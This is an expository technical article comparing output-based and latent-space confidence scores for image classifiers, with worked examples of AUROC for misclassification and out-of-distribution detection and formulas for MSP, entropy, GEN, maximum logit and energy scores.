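# Comparing output-based and latent-space confidence scores by AUROC for misclassification and out-of-distribution detection

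## What are the two tasks, and what is a confidence score?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. A confidence score is a number for each prediction, higher when the prediction should be trusted more. Engineers use confidence scores for two tasks. Misclassification detection means ranking a classifier's correct predictions above its wrong ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means ranking inputs from the same distribution as the training data above inputs from a different one.

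Some confidence scores use only the classifier's outputs, while others use its latent features, the internal activations from which it computes those outputs. Researchers usually compare the two kinds by AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks one group of inputs above another. A score that does well on one task often does badly on the other, and the ranking of the scores also changes with the network and the test data.

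Both tasks exist because a classifier can give a wrong label a high probability, with nothing else to indicate the error. A classifier for cats and dogs may label a blurred cat "dog", which is an error on a familiar kind of input. It will also label a photograph of an airplane "cat" or "dog", and both labels are wrong. The airplane example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025). In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it gave an average probability of 91% to whichever digit it predicted. The practice of testing one score on both tasks goes back to the same paper.

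### From input to label

A neural network classifier has two parts. The encoder, which contains all the layers but the last, turns an input x into a vector h of D numbers. These are the latent features. A linear last layer then turns h into C logits, one raw score for each of the C classes:

z = Wh + b

The matrix W has one row of weights per class, and b adds one constant per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

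p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which also has the highest logit. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) uses the same decomposition, as does most of the literature, though the symbols vary.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, ape and bear. If softmax receives logits of 2 for ape and 0 for bear, it gives "ape" a probability of about 88%. With logits of 4 and 0, the probability is about 98%. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a modest gap between them produces a probability near one. The probabilities also sum to one over the training classes, with no option for "neither". Given an image of a house number, the classifier still divides all the probability between ape and bear, and it can assign most of it to one of them.

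### Scores and thresholds

In selective classification, an engineer picks a threshold τ and accepts the prediction for input x when its confidence score s(x) is at least τ. Otherwise the engineer rejects the prediction and perhaps hands the input to a person. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) describes this as a classifier that produces the label, paired with a rejection function that determines whether to use it.

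The simplest output-based score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier gives its predicted class. A simple latent-space score is the negative distance from h to the features of the training data, so that inputs close to the training data score higher. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, call the two families "confidence-based" and "feature-based", while Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call them "head-side" and "feature-side".

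A confidence score need not be a probability, because only the order in which it ranks the inputs matters here. Doubling every score, or taking its logarithm, leaves the same inputs on each side of the threshold if the threshold is moved to match. Even MSP is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is right. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that wrong predictions had an average MSP of 80%. Correct predictions tended to score even higher, so MSP could still separate the two groups fairly well.

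A common threshold accepts 95% of inputs from the training distribution. Li and colleagues applied it to MSP and three other output-based scores on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On average, it also accepted more than 60% of the OOD inputs.

### Three groups of test inputs

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data. In practice, researchers treat the held-out test images of the training dataset as ID and take out-of-distribution (OOD) images from another source. The classifier gets some ID images right and others wrong, so a full test set has three groups (correct ID, wrong ID and OOD), which the two tasks sort differently.

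| Task | Should score higher | Should score lower |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | correct ID | wrong ID |
| OOD detection | correct ID and wrong ID | OOD |
| Selective classification with OOD inputs present | correct ID | wrong ID and OOD |

Suppose a test set has 1,000 ID images, of which the classifier gets 900 right, and 500 OOD images from new classes. Misclassification detection compares the 900 correctly classified images with the 100 errors and leaves out the OOD images. OOD detection compares all 1,000 ID images with the 500 OOD images. A system that must accept only trustworthy labels has to separate the 900 correctly classified images from the other 600.

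The two tasks conflict over the 100 misclassified ID images, because OOD detection improves when they score high, like the other ID images, while misclassification detection improves when they score low. Xia and Bouganis point out that confusing ID errors with OOD inputs does no harm in deployment, because the classifier should reject both. An evaluation of OOD detection alone still penalizes this confusion. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) adopt the joint goal of accepting correctly classified ID inputs and rejecting everything else, and observe that most research still studies the two tasks separately.

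Even the 2016 paper is inconsistent about whether the ID group for OOD detection includes misclassified inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel define the group as the correctly classified test examples when they describe their method, but they report using all test examples in the image experiments. The choice can make little difference for their CIFAR-10 network, which had an error rate of about 5%. It matters more for their network for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, because that network misclassified about 21% of its test images. The usual convention now is to include all ID inputs.

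### Failure labels and outlier labels

To evaluate a confidence score, a researcher needs to know which inputs should have received a low score. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, distinguish two labels for this. The failure label is 1 if the classifier's prediction differs from the true class and 0 otherwise. The outlier label is 1 if the input came from outside the training distribution and 0 otherwise. Anthony and Kamnitsas write AUROC_f for a score's AUROC against the failure label and AUROC_OOD for its AUROC against the outlier label.

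Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical ape-or-bear classifier. Its test images include a meerkat, a house number and apes of a breed missing from the training data. Given some possible predictions, the labels would be as follows.

| Image | Prediction | Failure label | Outlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear of a familiar kind | ape | 1 | 0 |
| Ape of an unfamiliar breed | ape | 0 | disputed |
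| Ape of an unfamiliar breed | bear | 1 | disputed |
| Meerkat | bear | 1 | 1 |
| House number | ape | 1 | 1 |

The failure and outlier labels agree on the meerkat and the house number, since no available answer is right. They disagree on the familiar bear, where evaluation by outlier label rewards a score for keeping a wrong prediction. For the unfamiliar ape, the failure label is easy to determine, but the outlier label depends on how much variety someone chooses to count as normal. The failure label also depends on the classifier, since a better network might get the bear right and change its label to 0, while the outlier label is the same for every network.

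Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much the labels differ by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every ID image. They used 27 OOD test sets and two network designs, and counted how many of the classifier's errors the detector caught. Across the 18 experiments with new classes, the median share caught was below 93%, and all the missed errors were on ID images. That share depends partly on the mix of images, since adding OOD images to a test set raises it. In experiments with altered versions of familiar images, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

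The distinction has since been used in safety engineering. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They use one monitor for inputs unlike the training data and another for inputs the network is likely to get wrong, because a network may handle some OOD inputs well and fail on some ID ones. They also check that weather, position and other operating conditions stay within the designers' specified limits.

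### New classes, changed appearances, near and far

Inputs can differ from the training distribution in two main ways. Under new-class shift, also called semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the training classes, as with the meerkat, the house number and the airplane shown to the cat-dog classifier. Every prediction on such an input is wrong. Under covariate shift, the input belongs to a training class but looks different from the training examples because of, for example, fog, a different hospital scanner, image noise or an unfamiliar breed. The classifier may be right or wrong on these inputs.

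Researchers disagree on whether covariate shift makes an input OOD. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work in the field uses OOD to mean new classes, though some authors also want to flag covariate shift because it tends to lower accuracy. *COOkeD* (2025) treats covariate-shifted inputs as ID, since the classifier should be able to label them. The "full-spectrum" benchmark, one of the tests in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), also counts covariate-shifted images as ID. Anthony and Kamnitsas, by contrast, trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without annotations, then used images containing those marks as their OOD sets. A photograph with a ruler would be ID under one protocol and OOD under the other, so readers need to know which protocol was used to interpret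 an AUROC_OOD figure.

Researchers who count covariate shift as OOD still have to decide how much shift makes an input OOD. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images step by step, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% at a brightness factor of 1 to 80.4% at 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. None of these steps is an obvious threshold. At a factor of 2, a detector that rejected every image would discard about four correct predictions for each error it removed.

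Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far OOD inputs hardly resemble them. Jaeger and colleagues count the meerkat as near, because only the animal in the picture is new, and the house number as far, because the whole context has changed. *COOkeD* similarly defines near OOD data as differing only in class, and far OOD data as also differing in style or quality. However, Anthony and Kamnitsas note that some authors apply "near OOD" to covariate shift such as their rulers. Jaeger and colleagues object to the usual meaning because tests for near OOD leave out an unfamiliar breed of ape, even though it is nearer to the training data than any new class.

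Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sort the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by measurement rather than judgement. They pass each dataset through CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and compute several distances between the resulting vectors. A dataset's group can depend on the training set. SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, is in the mid group for networks trained on the CIFAR datasets and in the far group for networks trained on TinyImageNet.

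### Why comparisons hold the classifier fixed

A post-hoc score can be computed on a trained classifier without retraining it. The choice of score doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so two post-hoc scores for the same classifier are compared on identical groups of correct ID, wrong ID and OOD inputs. Any difference in AUROC therefore comes from the scores themselves.

Scores that require special training lack this property. Jaeger and colleagues imagine three such scores that match on every image but whose training produces three different classifiers. One classifier makes more mistakes than the other two, and the extra mistakes fall on images with low scores. It has the highest AUROC_f of the three, even though its confidence values are no better. Methods that look harmless, such as Monte Carlo dropout, can have a similar effect. Monte Carlo dropout runs an input through the network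 many times with random units switched off and averages the results, which can change the predicted class and with it the failure label.

In OOD detection the group labels do not depend on the classifier, but the scores still do. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, retrained a 13-layer network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for inputs outside the training distribution. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs, the share of OOD scene photographs rejected rose from 46.3% to 98.9% for a network trained on house numbers, and from 14.0% to 39.1% for one trained on CIFAR-10. Gains this large from training alone could easily hide the difference between two scoring formulas.

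A change in training can also improve performance on one task while worsening it on the other. Li and colleagues (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the standard way and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD, but on ID images it had a higher average error rate among accepted predictions. If the researchers had also used a different score for each network, readers couldn't have told from those results whether the training or the score was responsible.

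## What does AUROC measure when it grades a confidence score?

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a confidence score, the curve shows the share of each group (correct and incorrect predictions, or in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs) that scores above the threshold as the threshold varies. The area summarizes the curve over all thresholds in one number.

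### Drawing the curve

Suppose a classifier makes seven predictions. The four correct ones score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and the three wrong ones score 0.85, 0.55 and 0.50. At a threshold of 0.80, an engineer accepts three of the four correct predictions and one of the three wrong ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the accepted share of the group that should score high, which is 3/4 here. The false positive rate (FPR) is the accepted share of the group that should score low, which is 1/3 here. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR for every threshold, starting with one too high for any prediction to be accepted.

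| Threshold | Newly accepted | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | correct | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.90 | correct | 2/4 | 0 |
| 0.85 | wrong | 2/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.80 | correct | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.60 | correct | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.50 | wrong | 1 | 1 |

Each correct prediction moves the curve up by 1/4, and each wrong one moves it right by 1/3. The area under this staircase is made up of three strips, each 1/3 wide, with heights of 2/4, 1 and 1, for a total of 5/6, or about 0.83. Papers often write this as 83%, and a "point" of AUROC then means 0.01.

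### Counting pairs

Each strip belongs to one wrong prediction, and its height is the share of correct predictions that score above that wrong one. The area is therefore the share of all correct-wrong pairs in which the correct prediction scores higher. The example has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The wrong prediction at 0.85 scores below two of the correct ones, and the wrong predictions at 0.55 and 0.50 score below all four. The correct prediction therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, which again gives 0.83.

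In general, let A be the group that should score high and B the group that should score low. AUROC is the probability that a random member of A outscores a random member of B, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P[s(a) > s(b)] + ½ P[s(a) = s(b)]

On a finite test set, each probability is the number of qualifying pairs divided by |A| × |B|. If the correct prediction at 0.80 had scored 0.85, it would have tied with a wrong one, and AUROC would have been 10.5/12, or 0.875. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) also defines a "conservative" version that counts ties as zero. The two versions agreed for every model in that paper, though rounding scores can create enough ties to make them differ noticeably.

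The number of correctly ordered pairs, counting each tie as half, is the Mann-Whitney U statistic. Henry Mann and Donald Whitney described it in 1947 as a way to test whether values in one group tend to exceed values in another. AUROC is U divided by its largest possible value, |A| × |B|.

Statisticians compute U from ranks to avoid checking every pair. In the example, the seven scores have ranks from 1 (for 0.50) to 7 (for 0.95), and the correct predictions have ranks 3, 4, 6 and 7, which sum to 20. The smallest possible sum of four ranks is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and U is the excess over that minimum, 20 − 10 = 10. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same rank test to confirm that MSP's AUROCs differed from chance.

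Some papers treat errors or OOD inputs as the positive group and use an uncertainty score, which is higher when the prediction deserves less trust. This choice doesn't affect AUROC, because swapping the groups and negating the score leaves the same pairs correctly ranked.

### Chance and reversed order

A score that ignores the input has an expected AUROC of 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the group that should score lower tends to score higher. Negating the score in the example would give an AUROC of 2/12, or 0.17. A score with a very low AUROC therefore still separates the groups, but in reverse order.

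A score with an AUROC of 0.5 can still carry information. Suppose two correct predictions score 0.6 and 0.7, and two wrong ones score 0.5 and 0.9. The correct prediction scores higher in two of the four correct-wrong pairs, so AUROC is 0.5, yet a rule that accepts only scores from 0.6 to 0.7 would separate the groups perfectly. AUROC only reflects rules that accept everything above a threshold, and no threshold separates these two groups.

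### Only the order matters

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) defines two scores f and g as equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every possible pair of distributions. It proves that they are equivalent if and only if f = φ(g) for some strictly increasing function φ.

A strictly increasing function preserves the order of every pair of scores, including ties, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. To prove the converse, we can treat two single inputs x and y as whole distributions. AUROC is then 1 if x scores higher, 0.5 if the scores tie and 0 if y scores higher. If f and g have the same AUROC for every such pair, they must order every pair of inputs in the same way. Matching each value of g with the corresponding value of f then gives the function φ.

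The theorem implies that MSP, its logarithm and its square have the same AUROC. They also have the same FPR at any fixed TPR. But scores with similar formulas can still rank inputs differently. Let q be the probability that an input is ID, and let m be the highest class probability the input would have if it were ID. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that an ideally trained network with an extra class for outliers gives its top training class a probability of qm. An ideal network trained instead to spread its probability evenly over the C training classes when it sees an outlier gives its top class qm + (1 − q)/C.

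With two classes, an input with q = 0.9 and m = 0.6 scores 0.54 on the first formula and 0.59 on the second. An input with q = 0.6 and m = 0.85 scores 0.51 and 0.71. The formulas rank the two inputs differently, so their AUROCs can differ on the same test set.

Equal AUROCs on a single test set are much weaker evidence than equivalence. Two scores can reach 0.83 by misplacing entirely different errors.

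### Group sizes and calibration

Because AUROC averages over pairs, its expected value does not depend on how many inputs each group has. If every wrong prediction in the example occurred twice, 20 of 24 pairs would be in the right order, and AUROC would still be 0.83. *OpenworldAUC* (2025) derives this property from the pairwise form and also criticizes AUROC for leaving out how well the classifier performs. A classifier that is right half the time can have the same AUROC_f as one that is right 99% of the time.

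Unlike AUROC, some measures depend on the proportions of the two groups. Hendrycks and Gimpel's network was wrong on about 5% of CIFAR-10 test images, so a detector that never flags an error is about 95% accurate on them. Their second metric, the area under the precision-recall curve, also changes with the proportions. A random score gets about 5% when errors are the positive group and about 95% when correct predictions are.

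AUROC also does not measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A score is calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples* that the 20% that are wrong do not count against calibration, whereas a ranking task requires errors to score lower than correct predictions.

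A score can be well calibrated but rank predictions poorly, or the reverse. If a classifier has 95% accuracy and every prediction scores 0.95, the score is calibrated, but its AUROC_f is 0.5. Conversely, MSP had an AUROC_f of 93% for Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network, even though its values on errors were high. Jaeger and colleagues therefore criticize judging failure detection by measures such as negative log-likelihood, which mix ranking with calibration.

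### Defining AUROC_f and AUROC_OOD

The two tasks use the same formula with different groups. For misclassification detection, let X_c be a random ID input that the classifier labels correctly and X_w a random ID input that it labels wrongly:

AUROC_f = P[s(X_c) > s(X_w)] + ½ P[s(X_c) = s(X_w)]

For OOD detection, let X_in be a random ID input and X_out a random OOD input:

AUROC_OOD = P[s(X_in) > s(X_out)] + ½ P[s(X_in) = s(X_out)]

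*A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) uses this pairwise probability, without the term for ties, to test 525 ImageNet classifiers. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) also uses this probability, and adds that the best possible score for the task is the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density at the input, or any increasing function of that ratio. The ratio does not involve the class labels.

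Both papers follow the usual convention, in which X_in can be any ID input. Under a second convention, X_in must be correctly classified. Jaeger and colleagues recommend dropping misclassified ID inputs this way when testing on new classes, because moving them to the other group would distract from the new classes.

Including misclassified ID images can change how a score compares with others. Xia and Bouganis compared MSP with Energy, an output-based score equal to log Σ_k exp(z_k), on a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using nature photographs from iNaturalist as OOD images. Energy separated OOD images from all ID images better than MSP did, but it had no meaningful advantage when the ID set included only correctly classified images. Its gain came from misclassified ID images, which it scored closer to the correctly classified ones than MSP did.

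The two conventions are related by simple arithmetic. A random ID input is correct with probability a, the classifier's accuracy, so

AUROC_OOD (all ID) = a × AUROC(correct ID, OOD) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong ID, OOD)

Cen and colleagues report separate AUROCs for correctly and incorrectly classified ID images, using a network trained on CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet as the OOD set. MSP had an AUROC of 84.69% for correct ID against OOD images and 50.64% for wrong ID against OOD images. Weighting these by the network's 73.28% accuracy and its error rate gives 75.59%, the value they report for all ID images. MSP could barely distinguish this network's ID errors from OOD images, and including those errors lowered the AUROC by nine points.

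AUROC_OOD under the usual convention can therefore rise just because the classifier makes fewer mistakes. Cen and colleagues trained the network in three ways, with accuracy increasing from 59.41% to 73.28%. The AUROC of MSP rose by about seven points when OOD images were compared with all ID images, but by only three when they were compared with correctly classified ID images.

### Pooling errors with OOD inputs

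A system that should reject both ID errors and OOD inputs needs a single AUROC with correct ID inputs in one group and everything else in the other. This pooled AUROC follows from the two separate ones. Pick a random input from the reject group. It is OOD with probability w, the OOD share of the group, and otherwise it is an ID error. Averaging over the two cases gives

AUROC_pooled = w × AUROC(correct ID, OOD) + (1 − w) × AUROC_f

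With 500 OOD images and 100 ID errors, w is 5/6, so OOD detection gets five times the weight of misclassification detection. The identity holds only if the OOD part uses the second convention, because the accept group contains only correct ID inputs.

The results of Cen and colleagues show how much information the pooled figure can leave out. The table compares MSP with ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before taking the MSP, and with PROSER, a training method that uses generated outliers. All values are percentages.

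| | MSP | ODIN | PROSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 73.28 | 72.08 | 68.08 |
| AUROC_f | 85.68 | 80.76 | 77.84 |
| Correct ID against OOD | 84.69 | 88.35 | 87.04 |
| Wrong ID against OOD | 50.64 | 64.36 | 62.57 |
| All ID against OOD | 75.59 | 81.65 | 79.23 |
| Pooled | 84.90 | 86.69 | 84.82 |

MSP is nearly eight points better than PROSER on errors and more than two points worse on OOD images, but their AUROC_pooled values are almost the same because OOD images make up most of the reject group. The reported values are consistent with an OOD set of 10,000 images, compared with 2,672 errors for the MSP network, which makes w about 0.79.

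A different mix would reverse the order of MSP and ODIN. If OOD images made up half the reject group, MSP would score 85.2% and ODIN 84.6% by the identity. ODIN overtakes MSP once the OOD share exceeds about 57%. The exact crossing point means little because the networks in the table differ slightly in accuracy, but the mix affects AUROC in general. Changing a group's size leaves AUROC unchanged only if the group's composition stays the same. Jaeger and colleagues prefer the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), partly because it also accounts for the classifier's accuracy.

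### How few errors there are

An AUROC from a test set is an estimate, and the estimate of AUROC_f is usually based on a small number of errors, because an accurate classifier makes few. AUROC_f is the share of correct predictions that score above an error, averaged over all errors. Moving one error from the bottom of the ranking to the top therefore lowers AUROC_f by one divided by the number of errors, which is 0.10 with ten errors.

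The same average gives a rough limit on the sampling error. Each share lies between 0 and 1, so if their mean is A, their standard deviation cannot exceed √(A(1 − A)). With m errors and far more correct predictions, the standard error of AUROC_f is at most about √(A(1 − A)/m). The table applies this limit to Hendrycks and Gimpel's results for MSP and, for comparison, to an imaginary small test set.

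| Test set | Images | Errors | AUROC_f | Standard error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 169 | 97% | 1.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 496 | 93% | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,070 | 87% | 0.7 points |
| Imaginary set, 99% accuracy | 1,000 | 10 | 93% | 8.1 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so even the CIFAR-10 figure could be off by two points either way. The actual standard error is usually smaller than the limit. Collecting more correctly classified images would hardly reduce it, because the small number of misclassified images is what limits precision.

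AUROC_OOD is often more precise because researchers can use thousands of images in both groups, but OOD sets vary widely in size. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested on 26,032 house-number images but only 300 classroom photographs. A confidence interval accounts only for the random draw of images from a given OOD dataset, so it can't be used to predict how the score would do on a different one.

### Testing the difference between two scores

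Researchers usually want to know whether one score beats another on the same classifier and the same inputs. Comparing two separate confidence intervals is a poor way to find out, because an unusually hard set of test images tends to lower both AUROCs together. The variance of the difference between AUROCs A₁ and A₂ is

Var(A₁ − A₂) = Var(A₁) + Var(A₂) − 2 Cov(A₁, A₂)

If two AUROC estimates each have a standard error of 2 points, their difference has a standard error of 2.8 points if they are independent, but only 0.9 points if their correlation is 0.9. With that correlation, a gap of 2 points would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

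*pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011), a paper on software for ROC analysis, compares the ROC curve of a clinical score from 141 patients with smoothed versions of the same curve. One smoothed version differed from the original by 1.5 points (p = 6 × 10⁻⁷) and another by 2.4 points (p = 0.3). The smaller difference was significant because that pair of estimates was more strongly correlated.

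Robin and colleagues' software offers two paired tests for comparing AUROCs computed on the same inputs. The bootstrap test resamples each group with replacement, keeping the group sizes fixed, and computes both AUROCs on the resampled inputs. It repeats this 2,000 times by default, and the standard deviation of the differences between the two AUROCs estimates the standard error of the observed difference. DeLong's test is much faster because it estimates the variances and covariance directly from the pair counts, without resampling. Robin and colleagues found that the two tests agreed closely in simulations.

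Both tests need the right unit of sampling. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* compares networks on 1,744 retinal images from 874 patients. Two eyes of one patient are not independent, so the study resamples patients in its bootstrap comparisons on this dataset, keeping each patient's images together. Resampling single images would have understated the uncertainty. The study also corrects its p-values for the number of comparisons, which is just as important when testing a dozen confidence scores on several OOD datasets.

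DeLong's test also assumes that the models are fixed and that the test inputs are independent of the training data, as *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains. These assumptions hold for two post-hoc scores computed from one trained classifier on a held-out test set, but not for scores from cross-validation, which retrains the model on overlapping parts of the data. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of models with equal expected performance. At a nominal error rate of 5%, DeLong's test found a significant difference in 21% of cases after one round of tenfold cross-validation and in 77% after 30 rounds.

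Even a valid test on one classifier doesn't account for variation from training. Another network of the same design, trained from a different random start, would learn different features and make different errors, so the AUROC gap between the two scores could shrink or change sign. Estimating that variation requires training several networks independently and computing both scores on each.

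## How are scores computed from a classifier's outputs?

Most output-based scores need no training data and no extra pass through the network, so they add almost no computation to classifying the input. Some depend on how high the top logit is and others on how far it exceeds the other logits, so they can rank the same inputs differently.

### Scores from the softmax probabilities

MSP, or max_k p_k, uses only the top probability. Softmax entropy uses all of them:

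H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and log C when every class has an equal share. Higher entropy means lower confidence, so the confidence score is the negative entropy, −H. The probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95.

In practice, entropy and MSP usually perform alike. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax probabilities from a uniform distribution, which equals log C − H, and its AUROCs closely tracked those of MSP. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports no significant gain from entropy on ordinary networks, which assign little probability to classes other than the predicted one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), the AUROCs of entropy and MSP never differed by more than 0.6 points.

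Generalized entropy (GEN), which *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) credits to a 2023 paper, gives small probabilities more weight. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier write it as

GEN = Σ_{k=1..M} p_(k)^γ (1 − p_(k))^γ

where p_(k) is the k-th largest probability and γ lies between 0 and 1. The confidence score is −GEN. With γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of 1% contributes 0.63 to the sum and a class with 50% contributes 0.87. Their contributions to ordinary entropy would be 0.05 and 0.35. GEN therefore responds strongly to small amounts of probability spread over many classes. It includes only the top M classes, which keeps a long tail of unlikely classes from dominating the sum. The price is two settings, γ and M, that someone has to choose.

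### What cross-entropy training does to the softmax

Most classifiers learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the average of −log p_y over training inputs, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct label y. Suppose the training data contain many nearly identical photographs, of which 70% are labeled "cat" and 30% "dog". If the network gives "cat" a probability of q and "dog" 1 − q, its average loss on them is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 at exactly q = 0.7.

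In general, let P(k|x) be the true probability of class k for input x. The expected loss at x is

−Σ_k P(k|x) log p_k(x) = H(P) + KL(P‖p)

The first term does not depend on the network. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero only when the softmax probabilities equal the true ones. At that minimum, MSP is the probability that the predicted label is right. Xia and Bouganis therefore expect softmax-based scores to best separate ID errors from correct predictions. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) cites Chow's rule, a 1970 result by which MSP would in that case be the optimal score for rejecting errors.

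Real networks only approximate this minimum, partly because larger logits keep lowering the loss on a training image even after the network classifies it correctly, which pushes MSP toward 1. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this effect.

The argument also covers only inputs from the training distribution, because the loss is an average over that distribution. Two networks that agree on every training input have the same loss, even if one gives a house number an MSP of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.99. For an input from a new class, every prediction is wrong, but MSP cannot fall below 1/C, and its value depends on how the network extrapolates. In the *Generative Cross-Entropy* experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled house numbers very confidently in some training runs but not in others. Across runs, the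 AUROC of entropy had a standard deviation of 3.4 points with house numbers as the OOD set and 0.5 with CIFAR-100.

### Scores from the logits

The logit margin is the gap between the two largest logits, z_(1) − z_(2). It equals log(p_(1)/p_(2)), so it can also be calculated from the probabilities, and it depends only on the top two classes. Cattelan and Silva trace its use for rejecting predictions to a 1990 system by Yann Le Cun and others.

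*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit, max_k z_k, as a score for classifiers with hundreds of classes. Such classifiers often have several classes that look alike. Suppose a photograph of a dog produces a logit of 10 for each of four similar breeds and far lower logits for everything else. The maximum logit is 10, but the MSP is about 0.25, which suggests an unfamiliar image even though the network has only failed to distinguish between the breeds.

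*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score, log Σ_k exp(z_k). Free energy in physics has the opposite sign, so some papers call this quantity "negative energy". The score always lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus log C. For the dog it is about 11.4, because the exponentials of the four breeds' logits add up. Like MSP, it is a post-hoc score. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, applies it to a trained network by replacing the MSP formula.

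The energy score is based on an analogy with models that assign each input a probability density proportional to exp(Energy), so that ranking inputs by energy also ranks them by density. Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training supports this analogy because it raises the energy score of training inputs. A small gradient step of size η on the logits adds η(1 − p_y) to the correct logit and subtracts ηp_k from each of the others, which changes the energy score by about η(p_y − Σ_k p_k²). This change is never negative when the correct class already has the highest probability.

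The training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities. Adding 100 to every logit of one input would leave its loss unchanged but raise its energy score by 100. Training therefore does not force energy to match the input density, and only experiments can show how well energy works as a score.

### What softmax removes

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the top class connects MSP, maximum logit and energy:

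log MSP = z_max − log Σ_k exp(z_k) = maximum logit − energy

Adding a constant to every logit raises both terms on the right by the same amount, so MSP stays the same. Softmax thus removes the overall level of the logits, which the maximum logit and energy retain. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number nearly equal MSPs of 1.00 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

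The scores can also rank two images in opposite orders. For example, a three-class network might produce logits of (10, 8, 0) for image A and (5, 0, 0) for image B.

| Score | Image A | Image B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.99 | B |
| Negative entropy | −0.37 | −0.08 | B |
| Negative GEN (γ = 0.1, M = 3) | −1.96 | −1.86 | B |
| Logit margin | 2 | 5 | B |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 5 | A |
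| Energy | 10.13 | 5.01 | A |

Image A has a higher top logit than image B, but A also has a second high logit and B does not. If the softmax probabilities are accurate, A's label has a 12% chance of being wrong and B's only 1%, so MSP is a better guide to errors than energy here. These probabilities don't directly show whether A or B is more likely to be OOD. Output-based scores can therefore behave differently from one another, and a result for MSP may not carry over to energy.

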